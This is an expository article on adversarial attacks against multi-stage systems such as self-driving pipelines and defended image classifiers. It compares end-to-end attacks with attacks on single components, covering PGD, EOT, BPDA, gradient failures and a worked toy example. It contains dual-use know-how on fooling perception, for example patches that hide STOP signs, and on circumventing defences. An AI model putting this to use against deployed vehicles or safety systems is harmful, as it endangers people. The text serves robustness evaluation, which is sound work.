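# Attacking One Component or the Whole System: Adversarial Attacks on Perception-and-Policy Pipelines

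## Multi-stage systems and the two ways to attack them

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a search for an input that causes it to make a mistake. Early research focused on single models, mostly image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Systems that act in the world tend to have more parts. A self-driving car usually has a model that interprets the camera image, a part that decides where to drive, and ordinary control software that turns the wheel. Robots and web agents often have a similar structure.

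In an end-to-end attack on a multi-stage system, the attacker searches for an input that makes the final behaviour go wrong, taking every stage into account. In a component attack, the attacker searches for an input that corrupts the output of one stage, such as the camera model's reading of the road, hoping the error will spread to later stages. Some researchers argue that component attacks sometimes work better, which is surprising because an end-to-end attack optimises exactly what the attacker wants.

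### A car as a chain of stages

Take a car with one front camera, driving towards a STOP sign. At time t the camera delivers an image oₜ. The perception model f combines this image with the belief bₜ₋₁, an internal summary of the scene so far, and produces an updated belief bₜ. The policy π reads the belief and chooses an action aₜ. A controller C turns the action into commands uₜ for steering, throttle and brake:

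bₜ = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁),  aₜ = π(bₜ),  uₜ = C(aₜ)

The symbols f, b and π come from *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a vision system that turns its camera to get a second look at a suspicious scene. That system's policy rotates the camera directly, so it needs no controller. The belief is normally a vector of numbers inside a neural network and can't be read as a list of objects. The commands move the car, which changes the next image, so the system runs in a closed loop. In a test on recorded images, the loop is open because the commands can't affect the next image.

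Real driving agents fit this picture only loosely. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the open-source agents that research teams submitted to a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. In many of them, f and π share a single network that turns the camera image directly into waypoints, the points on the road ahead that the car should pass through. A PID controller, a standard feedback rule that corrects the gap between where the car is heading and where it should head, then converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. Two of the agents also ignore the network and steer by GPS if the waypoints point too far away from the next stop on the route, so a wrong output from the network doesn't necessarily cause a wrong turn.

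In this field, "end-to-end" can also describe the driving system itself. *AD²* (2026) contrasts modular driving systems, which keep perception, prediction and planning separate, with end-to-end systems, which map sensor data to control signals through one differentiable pipeline that engineers can train as a whole. An end-to-end attack can target either type. The newer end-to-end systems can still have stages. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts specialised modular networks as one of the two dominant end-to-end designs.

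### Adversarial examples, patches and access

An adversarial example, in the classic sense, is an image x′ that differs very little from an ordinary image x but makes a model give the wrong answer. Attacks usually limit the difference by allowing each pixel value to change by at most some ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value on the 0–255 scale can change by at most 8, which people rarely notice.

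An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within one region of the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana. The image classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. For a car, the patch is the more realistic threat because an attacker can glue a poster to a sign but would struggle to edit pixels between the camera and the computer.

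How the attacker finds such an input depends on access. White-box access means knowing a model's architecture and weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker either sends inputs and observes the outputs, or computes the attack on a similar public model and hopes it also works on the target. Transfer can succeed much less often than expected. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tried published patch attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of the combinations tested, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows the model that reads a web page but not the filter that cleans the page first.

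An attacker may have more access to some parts of a multi-stage system than to others. Wong and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded the image model's weights from a public repository but knows nothing about the controller or the GPS rules. This attacker cannot compute a gradient through the whole car without guessing how the other parts work. A component attack is then the natural choice, whatever its merits, because the image model is the only part whose gradients the attacker can compute.

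The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the output the attacker chose. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only inputs that the systems handle correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate. For a system with several stages, one must also specify which stage's output is being measured. If a patch hides the STOP sign from f in 90 of 100 frames, the component-level success rate is 90%. The system-level effect is whether the car drives through the junction, and the ten remaining frames may be enough to make it brake.

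### Searching with gradients

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test. Let L(x, y) be a loss, a number that grows as the model's output for x moves away from the correct answer y. One step of the attack is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)) )

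In words:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in that direction.
4. Clip any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range (this is the projection, Proj), and go back to step 2.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. A weak run may use ten steps, while a strong one may use up to thousands, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. That evidence comes from single classifiers with well-behaved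 gradients. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, multiplies the derivatives of all the operations between the pixels and the loss. A single operation without a usable derivative can therefore ruin the result, and long pipelines contain many operations that might lack one.

Attackers have two standard repairs. One deals with randomness. An image that fools a classifier from one angle often stops working when the camera moves, and a defence that adds random noise to its input produces a different gradient every time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the camera problem with expectation over transformation (EOT). Their method draws n random transformations t₁ … tₙ, such as rotations or changes of light, and follows the average gradient:

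∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(tₖ(x), y)

They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. The same averaging works when the defence itself is random, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), an attack with 20 PGD steps and 8 random draws per step needed 160 full runs of the defence for each recording, and the experiment covered only 240 recordings.

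The other repair deals with steps that have no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forwards, rounding included, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient backwards. If a filter g cleans the image before it reaches the model f, then g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient of f(g(x)) is then approximated by the gradient of f at the point g(x). The forward pass has to use the real step, because when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

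Running the search through such a step can restore part of an attack's success rate. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a shopping agent whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 21.6% under JPEG compression. Optimising through the compression raised it to 53.3%, recovering less than half of the loss. Some defences are harder to overcome. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it with a generative model, and Wang, Zheng and their co-authors consider the usual combination of BPDA and EOT ineffective against it. They get better results by using a faster, differentiable purifier as a stand-in. An attacker who includes the whole system in the search therefore depends on how good these approximations are.

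### What "attacking a sub-module" can mean

Papers use this phrase for quite different set-ups, and a result from one does not carry over to another without further argument.

The mildest attack on a single module changes only the objective. The attacker still alters what the camera sees, but scores each attempt by that module's output. Wu and colleagues attack their own system's perception model this way, searching for a patch that maximises ‖b − b⁺‖², the squared distance between the belief with the patch in view and the belief b⁺ for the same scene without it. In a separate attack, they target the policy π with a patch meant to make it output "no movement", so that the camera never gets a second view. Both patches reach the system through the camera, so anyone with a printer could use them.

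An attacker can also leave other modules out of the search or replace them with simpler ones. Backpropagating through only four camera movements took nearly 90 GB of graphics memory, so Wu and colleagues replaced the policy with a surrogate that moves the camera at random, and averaged over its movements. This amounts to EOT applied to a policy. The choice to use a surrogate is independent of where the objective sits. One of their attacks uses the surrogate and keeps the objective on the final prediction, while the attack on the belief uses the surrogate and moves the objective too. If the belief attack outperformed an attack through the full pipeline, a reader could not immediately tell whether the new objective or the surrogate was responsible. With either objective, the finished patch has to be tested on the real policy before its success rate can be applied to the whole system.

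The most invasive version skips the sensors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, write a driving network as a chain in which module Mᵢ turns the output Qᵢ₋₁ of its predecessor into Qᵢ, and add noise at the joints:

Qᵢ = Mᵢ(Qᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ₋₁)

Besides the camera image, the method disturbs the internal data on other road users, the map, the predicted movements and the car's own intentions. A sticker on a road sign can't change this internal data directly. The attacker needs to write into the memory of the running software, and somebody with that much control could presumably send false commands straight to the brakes. The method is still useful as a diagnostic because it measures how badly the later modules react to corrupted data, but it doesn't show whether any image could cause that corruption.

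### The claim in dispute

Wu and colleagues argue for component attacks in an appendix. They write that an end-to-end attack may not always be the most effective, particularly against defences with a complex forward pass, and that "targeting the weakest component is often sufficient."

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which describes a later version of the system, repeats the warning about end-to-end attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already given similar advice for defences made of many parts in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Fooling one part is often easy, but it is "sufficient" only if the whole system then fails. The attacker also has to know which part is "weakest". *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* tested a simulated car with separate modules for detecting the lane and predicting the steering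 angle. Perturbations aimed at the steering predictor made the car fail quickly, while those aimed at lane detection had to be much larger for a comparable effect. A tester who had tried only lane detection would therefore have thought the car fairly robust.

That tester's problem is why people who evaluate defences care about the claim as much as attackers do. Wu and colleagues were defenders looking for the hardest test of their own system. Because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, a defender has to show that none exists, which no finite set of experiments can do. A system's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness, and a weak attack gives a misleadingly high bound. Evaluators have often made this mistake. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, seven had looked strong largely because they deprived the attacker of useful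 gradients. Six of those seven then failed completely and the other failed partially. If the claim about components is right, an evaluator who runs only an end-to-end attack on a long pipeline risks overestimating its robustness in the same way.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. If they fool the camera model and report that the car is unsafe, they may have missed a controller that would have kept it in its lane. To avoid both mistakes, evaluators can run several attacks, including component attacks, and score each by its effect on the complete system. Lin and colleagues already score defences by the worst result in a set of attacks. Under that rule, adding a component attack can only lower the robustness score or leave it unchanged.

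## Why a search through the whole system can miss what a search on one part finds

Wu and colleagues' claim runs into a simple inequality. Let S be the set of perturbations an attacker may use, for example all patches of a given size, and let J(δ) measure how badly the whole system fails under the perturbation δ. For a car approaching a STOP sign, J could be the probability that it doesn't brake. An end-to-end attack looks for the δ* in S with the highest J. A component attack looks for the δ′ in S with the highest K, where K is a quantity defined on one stage, such as the error in the perception model's belief. Then

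J(δ*) ≥ J(δ′)

because δ′ is also a member of S, and δ* is by definition the member that makes J largest. This holds for any system, however many stages it has.

A component attack δ′ therefore can't beat the best end-to-end attack δ*, but it can beat δ̂, the attack that a real end-to-end search returns, which may be much weaker than δ*. If an experiment finds J(δ′) > J(δ̂), the end-to-end search missed a stronger attack. The optimiser may have got stuck, or the attacker may have run out of memory or time, or not known enough about one of the stages to search through it.

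The comparison is fair only if both attackers choose their attacks from the same set S. If an attack succeeds with noise added inside the system, like the noise Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, that can't show that an end-to-end search through the camera input failed.

Athalye and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to spot broken evaluations. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The success rate should also rise when the attacker may change the image more, and reach 100% when there is no limit. A component attack that beats an end-to-end attack is a similar warning sign. The evaluator can partly fix the problem by starting the end-to-end search from δ′ and keeping the best perturbation found along the way, which guarantees a result at least as good as the component attack's.

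### A worked example

A toy system with two inputs is enough to make an end-to-end search fail. The attacker chooses a perturbation (p₁, p₂) with |p₁| + |p₂| ≤ 1, so any budget spent on one input is gone for the other. The perception model turns the perturbation into a belief made of two numbers:

u = 3·p₁,  v = 0.9 − 0.8·p₂

Think of v as the model's confidence that there is a STOP sign ahead, and of u as something irrelevant to braking, like the colour of the sky. The policy brakes with probability

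σ(40(v − 0.3)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With no perturbation, v is 0.9, the sigmoid's argument is 24, and the car is practically certain to brake, which the attacker wants to prevent.

Suppose the attacker runs a gradient attack on the braking probability itself, starting from the clean input. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which at x = 24 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. But neural networks commonly run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds σ(24) to exactly 1 and calculates the derivative as 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Backpropagation multiplies the other derivatives by this zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

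*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates where this rounding begins for softmax, which generalises the sigmoid to several classes: at about 16.6 in single precision and 36.7 in double precision. The attack would therefore work in double precision. The slope in p₂ would be only about −10⁻⁹, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of the slope doesn't matter.

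A component attack could maximise the squared change in the belief, the objective Wu and colleagues used against their own perception model. Here the squared change is 9p₁² + 0.64p₂². Using the whole budget on p₁ gives 9 and using it on p₂ gives 0.64, so the maximum is at p₁ = ±1. This changes the belief as much as the budget allows, but v is still 0.9 and the car brakes exactly as before.

A component attack that lowers v does far better. It sets p₂ = 1, which lowers v to 0.1 and the sigmoid's argument to −8, so the probability of braking falls to about 0.0003.

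An end-to-end attack can also succeed if the attacker changes the loss. The sigmoid always rises with its argument, so the attacker can minimize the argument instead of the probability. The argument is 40(v − 0.3) = 24 − 32p₂. Its gradient is −32 in p₂ and 0 in p₁ at every point, so the p₂ component never rounds to zero.

| Search | Perturbation (p₁, p₂) | Belief (u, v) | Probability of braking |
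|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, on the probability, in single precision | (0, 0) | (0, 0.9) | ≈ 1 |
| Component, largest change in belief | (±1, 0) | (±3, 0.9) | ≈ 1 |
| Component, lowest v | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.0003 |
| End-to-end, on the sigmoid's argument | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.0003 |

The successful component attack beats the naive end-to-end attack and ties with the better one, as the inequality requires. It works only if its proxy objective targets a quantity that the next stage uses. Braking depends on v and not on u, so an attacker who knows to target v already knows something about the policy. A component attack therefore needs some knowledge of what the policy responds to, even if it doesn't use the policy's gradients.

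The naive attack fails because of its loss, not because it runs through the whole system. Still, the flat region gives the component attack an advantage. Halfway through the budget, at p₂ = 0.5, v has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, but the car still brakes with probability 0.9997. Someone who measures v sees steady progress throughout, while someone who measures only braking sees none until p₂ gets close to 0.75, where the braking probability falls past one half.

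In this example, PGD with random restarts would usually get the naive attack out of the flat region. The gradient is nonzero once p₂ exceeds about 0.23, and roughly 30% of random starts land there, so ten restarts would all miss only about 3% of the time. Random starts are less likely to work on images. In a linear model with 100,000 equally influential pixels, random changes typically move the output by well under 1% of what a coordinated change of the same size achieves. A few steps of the component attack on v are a better start, because an end-to-end search can continue from there once v has left the flat region.

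### Flat gradients in real classifiers

This failure has occurred in practice, even in classifiers with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained image models to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. For two convolutional networks trained on plain bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles in the test.

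One of those networks, a ResNet-20, kept 100% accuracy under the standard attack even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. That figure can't be right, since such an attacker could paste in a picture of an empty bubble. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy loss, which is computed from probabilities, with the difference between the two logits. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Accuracy under the unlimited attack fell to 0%. This is the same change as replacing the sigmoid with its argument in the toy example.

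Their two sample images also fit the arithmetic of Barron and colleagues. In a softmax classifier, the gradient on the winning class becomes zero when its logit leads by 16.6, but the gradients on the other classes stay nonzero until the lead reaches about 88. One ballot image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of nearly 98, and its gradient was zero. The other had a gap of about 37, and its gradient was nonzero.

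The same problem had earlier distorted tests of defended classifiers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a model that classifies small photographs and divided all its logits by 10, 100 or 1,000. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model's decisions stay the same. Before the division, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits made the attack's estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate.

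Croce and Hein proposed a loss that makes such rescaling unnecessary. It divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Across 43 models trained for robustness, changing only the loss from cross-entropy to the new one lowered average accuracy under their improved version of PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%.

A small gradient can be unreliable even when it isn't zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that rounding adds an error with a fixed upper limit, so the smaller the true gradient, the larger the share of the computed gradient that may be error. They rescale the logits by the gap between the two largest and derive the scaling factor that minimizes the relative error. Their attack outperformed attacks that use the older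 losses, including Croce and Hein's, on three standard image datasets.

Some steps have no useful slope in any number format. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four driving planners that score a fixed list of candidate trajectories and drive the one with the highest score. Picking a maximum is a step of this kind, because small changes in the scores make no difference until the winner changes. For the purpose of computing gradients, the attack replaces the choice with a weighted average of the candidates:

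τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(β·ℓ)ᵥ · τᵥ

Here τᵥ is a candidate trajectory, ℓᵥ is its score, and β sets how strongly the average favours the best-scoring candidates. The planner still makes its usual hard choice when the finished attack is run. An end-to-end search can succeed despite this step. With 20 PGD steps and pixel changes of at most 8/255, the attack met the researchers' success criterion every time on all four planners and produced collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenarios.

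### Long chains and closed loops

A closed loop is harder, because the chain grows with every time step. Let sₜ stand for the complete state at time t, including the car's position, the surrounding traffic and the belief. How much a change at the start affects the state T steps later is a product of matrices:

∂s_T/∂s₀ = A_T · A_T₋₁ · … · A₁

Each Aₜ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the state at one step responds to the state before it. Over 400 steps, a small change grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶ if every step magnifies it by 10%, and shrinks to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its original size if every step reduces it by 10%. A patch that stays in view adds a new contribution at every step, so the gradient is a sum of Jacobian products of many different lengths.

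In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tried to train a policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by backpropagating the reward through 400 steps of simulated physics. Despite an extensive search over settings, they never got a useful policy. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. They computed in double precision, so rounding wasn't the main cause. Clipping large gradients didn't help. They were adjusting the policy's weights rather than an attacker's patch, but the product of Jacobians is the same in both cases, so an attacker should expect the same difficulty.

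How much the gradients grow depends on the system as well as on the length of the rollout. When Metz and colleagues shrank the policy's initial weights by a factor of 100, the Jacobians stopped magnifying changes and the gradients did not explode. The worst case is a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until the outcomes are unrelated. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients inevitably diverge when the internal state of a recurrent network settles into chaos. A recurrent network carries its state from one step to the next, much as the pipeline carries the belief bₜ.

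Driving along a lane is presumably much closer to the opposite extreme. A good controller corrects small deviations, so the influence of an early frame fades and its gradient vanishes. The small gradient may then be accurate, because a brief disturbance at the start has little effect on where the car ends up. In the toy example, by contrast, the gradient was zero but a large enough change in p₂ turned braking off. An attacker can't tell from the gradient alone which situation applies.

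The usual remedy for exploding gradients is to cut the chain into shorter pieces. The Ant learned to walk when the pieces were the right length, but when they were very short it learned to lunge forward and stay on its feet, which earns reward quickly but doesn't keep it moving forward. In effect, the very short pieces had replaced the objective with one that favored immediate reward. An attacker who backpropagates through only a few frames takes the same risk, and may find a patch that makes the car swerve briefly without leaving its lane. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) also splits long trajectories into segments, and compares ways to estimate the reward after each cut.

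Newer methods have made gradients through simulated physics more useful than they were in 2021. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that when a robot's foot hits the ground, a small shift in position can change the gradient drastically. The method simulates several slightly shifted copies of the contact in parallel and averages them, which is similar to EOT. Policies trained this way worked on a real humanoid robot without further training. The method also needed fewer samples and less training time than PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't differentiate through the physics, whereas in the earlier Ant experiments PPO had easily beaten every gradient-based attempt.

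Aditya and colleagues note that averaging derivatives generally can't recover the effect of a sudden jump. This matters for systems with hard rules, such as two of Wong and colleagues' driving agents, which jump in this way when they switch to GPS steering. The derivatives look ordinary on either side of the switch, and averaging them doesn't show that crossing the threshold changes what steers the car.

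An attacker can get around this by averaging outcomes instead of derivatives. The attacker tries many small random changes to the input, runs the system on each, and moves towards the changes that did more damage. This method registers a jump whenever some of the trials cross it. Metz and colleagues show that such black-box estimates can be less noisy than backpropagation when the loss has many small, steep ripples. However, the number of trials needed tends to grow with the number of input values, and an image has many. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend black-box attacks for losses that are hard to differentiate, so an evaluator shouldn't judge the whole system on a failed gradient search alone.

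### What the full gradient costs

Even a well-behaved gradient may take too much memory to compute. Plain backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so a rollout of N steps takes about N times the memory of a single step. Checkpointing stores only some of the results and recomputes the rest, which reduces the factor to about √N, or 20 for a rollout of 400 steps. That can still be too much with a large vision model in the loop, given how much memory Wu and colleagues needed for only four camera movements.

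Time is the other constraint, and *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) provides a direct comparison. It searches for traffic situations in the CARLA simulator that make a self-driving car crash, by perturbing the steering and acceleration of the other cars. Moving another car changes the distance to a collision directly, and also indirectly, because the self-driving car detects the movement and reacts. The gradient of the indirect effect has to pass through the image renderer and the driving policy.

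Hanselmann and colleagues gave each method 180 seconds per route on one graphics card. The search found a collision in 75.8% of scenarios with the full gradient and in 82.5% with the direct part alone. An iteration took 3.27 seconds with the full gradient and 1.90 seconds with the direct part alone, so the search could run many more iterations when it left out the indirect part. The ranking could well reverse with no time limit, and Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect part will matter more as driving policies get harder to attack.

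This result supports only part of the case for component attacks. The researchers left out the policy's gradient, but the objective was still a collision, and every iteration ran the real policy forwards to see how the car would respond. So the experiment is good evidence that an attacker can skip stages when computing gradients, but it is no evidence for moving the objective to an earlier stage.

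Searching the whole system takes much more computation when the video is realistic. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate dangerous scenes for training two camera-based planners. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and an attack needs around 60 renders. Even a search without gradients would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes, and differentiating through the renderer was infeasible.

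The researchers instead attacked a copy that needs less compute. It consists of the planner's own planning module, with its weights frozen, and a small adapter that feeds it the true positions of the surrounding cars in place of camera images. The search then took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. When the researchers rendered the finished scenes and ran the real planners on them, one collided with the attacking car in 32 of 50 scenes and the other in 26 of 50. Some attacks that worked on the copy failed on the real system, but a success rate above one half is impressive for a search that used no camera images.

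Leaving out perception was reasonable here because Seyam and colleagues had first checked where these planners fail. In about 96% of the planners' collisions in a closed-loop test, the planner had detected the other car before hitting it.

The copy also relied on having the planner's weights. Without them, an attacker would have to substitute another planner, and there are signs that this would make the attack much weaker. Training one planner on scenes aimed at it cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while training it on scenes aimed at a second planner cut the rate by only 6.7. These figures measure the scenes' value as training data, not as attacks, but they suggest that the two planners have rather different weaknesses. An attacker who can run the complete system can still use trial and error. The best black-box method in the CARLA experiment still found collisions in 68.3%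 of scenarios, though this was well behind the gradient methods.

### Proxies that miss the failure

Because of these difficulties, a component attack can beat an end-to-end attack, but only if its objective leads to the final failure. When J always rises with K, the best component attack is also the best end-to-end attack, and the inequality becomes an equality. In the toy example, lowering v meets this condition, but changing the belief as much as possible does not, however much computation the attack uses. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many published evaluations of defences, where the loss was such a poor proxy that an attack could fail even with a perfect optimiser.

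The driving planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked are a realistic counterpart to the toy example. One attack they tried pushes the image encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values, which is very close to maximising the change in belief. Their own attack targets the planned trajectory and rewards reckless forward motion, sideways drift and abrupt braking. It consistently did more damage under the same limit on pixel changes, probably because the planner only chooses among fixed candidates. A large change in the features doesn't alter the plan if the same candidate still ranks first, and a small change in the right direction can move a dangerous candidate into first place.

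The end-to-end attack does better here, but the conditions suit it. It covers one planning decision at a time, and the only step without a usable derivative has a good smooth substitute. Its objective is still a proxy, since sideways drift isn't the same as leaving the road, but drift is much closer to the behaviour that matters than the encoder's features are.

Later stages can also undo an attack that succeeds against one component. Mahmood and colleagues used only the classifier's weights to compute perturbations that make empty bubbles look filled. They then printed the bubbles, scanned them and passed them through a denoising network before classification. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the digital attack had reduced the accuracy of all six models on these bubbles to zero, so the digital results could not be used to predict which models would recover after printing, scanning and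 denoising. Two of the convolutional networks returned to 100% accuracy, while the simplest model, a linear classifier, stayed at zero.

The researchers suggest that future attacks include the denoiser in the search, which might restore some of the attack's effectiveness. The search would still need a stand-in for the printer and scanner, or a set of random distortions to average over.

In some fields, researchers know from theory which proxies are safe. Metz and colleagues give the example of physicists who want a stiffer material. They can optimise the vibrations of its atoms near equilibrium without differentiating through a long simulation, because they know how those vibrations determine stiffness. Nobody has a comparable theory linking a detector's mistakes to a car's path, so an attacker has to measure the link, for instance by running the complete system periodically during the component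 attack and checking that J rises along with K. The detector's errors may increase steadily without changing how the car drives, for example because a tracker filters out objects that appear or vanish for only a frame or two.

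## Defended image classifiers: attack the whole defence or one part of it

The advice to attack the weakest part comes from work on defended image classifiers. A defence adds stages to an ordinary classifier, such as a filter that cleans the image first or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. These systems have several stages but no closed loop, and different teams have attacked the same ones with different methods, so the two kinds of search can be compared fairly directly.

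In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one. Most of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack. The new attacks used well-known tools such as PGD, BPDA and EOT, and were simpler than the ones that had failed. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

Two of the six themes the researchers drew from this work seem to conflict. T1 is the advice to attack the full defence, or something close to it, including every component if possible, and especially filters. Under T2, the attacker looks for the one or two components whose failure would make the whole defence fail and targets only those, which can make an attack simpler, stronger and easier to optimise. Wu and colleagues' remark about the weakest component is essentially T2.

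By the paper's count, seven of the thirteen defences illustrate T1 and six illustrate T2, including four that illustrate both. The remaining four illustrate neither. An attack can follow both themes, for example by optimising the output of one part while computing gradients through most of the defence.

### Where one part was enough

The clearest T2 case is a generative classifier from 2019. For each possible class, an encoder turns the input into random latent vectors, two decoders try to rebuild the input and its label from them, and four scores measure the result. A detector then rejects inputs whose class probabilities look unusual. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the system first extracts features from the image with part of a standard network, VGG, and all later stages use those features.

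Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four scores didn't matter equally, and found that only one, the error in the rebuilt label, varied much between classes. Running PGD on that score alone cut accuracy below 5%, although the detector still caught 10% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. They then tried to beat the detector by directly minimising the statistic it checks. This failed, and it took a lot of computation because the statistic depends on the scores of all classes.

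What finally worked ignored the classifier's scores and the detector altogether. The attacker picks an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searches for an x′ that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

where Φ(x) stands for the VGG features of x. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, this attack succeeded every time. The attacks in the original evaluation hadn't brought accuracy to zero even at 25/255.

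This is a component attack in the strict sense, and it beat an attempt to optimise what the detector measures. It works because the later stages receive only Φ(x′). If those features match those of an ordinary picture of a truck, the classifier will output "truck" and nothing unusual will reach the detector. Matching features is also a much better objective than maximising the change in belief, which failed in the toy example. It moves the internal representation to a point where the attacker already knows how the later stages will react, rather than just away from where it started.

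A second defence, from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, applies two tests to each input. The classifier's prediction must stay stable when the defence adds a little noise, and an attack must be able to change the input's label within a certain number of steps. Ordinary images usually pass both tests. The defence's designers had tried to beat it by minimising a sum of four loss terms, two of which had no usable derivative. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could minimise all four at once.

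They split the problem in two. First they ran 100 steps of PGD on the classifier alone, which produced an image x′ that the classifier confidently got wrong. Then they blended it with the original image:

x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

The attack used a binary search over α to find a blend that passed both tests. The search moved deeper into the wrong class when a blend was too sensitive to noise, and moved back when a blend was too far from the boundary between classes. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The attack computed gradients only through the classifier, but it ran every candidate blend through the complete defence.

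Some attacks labelled T2 left out very little of the defence. One defence trains many networks, each for a different yes-or-no classification of the image, and treats their outputs as an error-correcting code. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure was suspicious, because a perturbation that large can turn any image into a uniform grey square. It was so high because a needless chain of sigmoids and logarithms after the networks made the gradients numerically unstable.

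Tramèr and colleagues removed the final sigmoids and a logarithm, and used a loss based on the logits instead. Accuracy fell below 20%, and repeated runs brought it below 5%. The gradients still passed through every network, so this is an end-to-end attack with a better loss, like the attack that ignored the sigmoid in the toy example.

EMPIR, which classifies by majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision, is similar. The attack left out only the vote, replacing it with the average of the three networks' probabilities. It worked even though the average is in principle a poor proxy, since two networks can win the vote when the third disagrees completely.

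| Defence labelled T2 | Original evaluation | New attack | What the gradients skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy above 0% at ε = 25/255 | 0% at 8/255 | Everything after the VGG features |
| Weakness into a Strength | Standard PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time at ε = 0.1 | 0% on CIFAR-10, under 1% on ImageNet | Both detection tests |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% | Final sigmoids and a logarithm |
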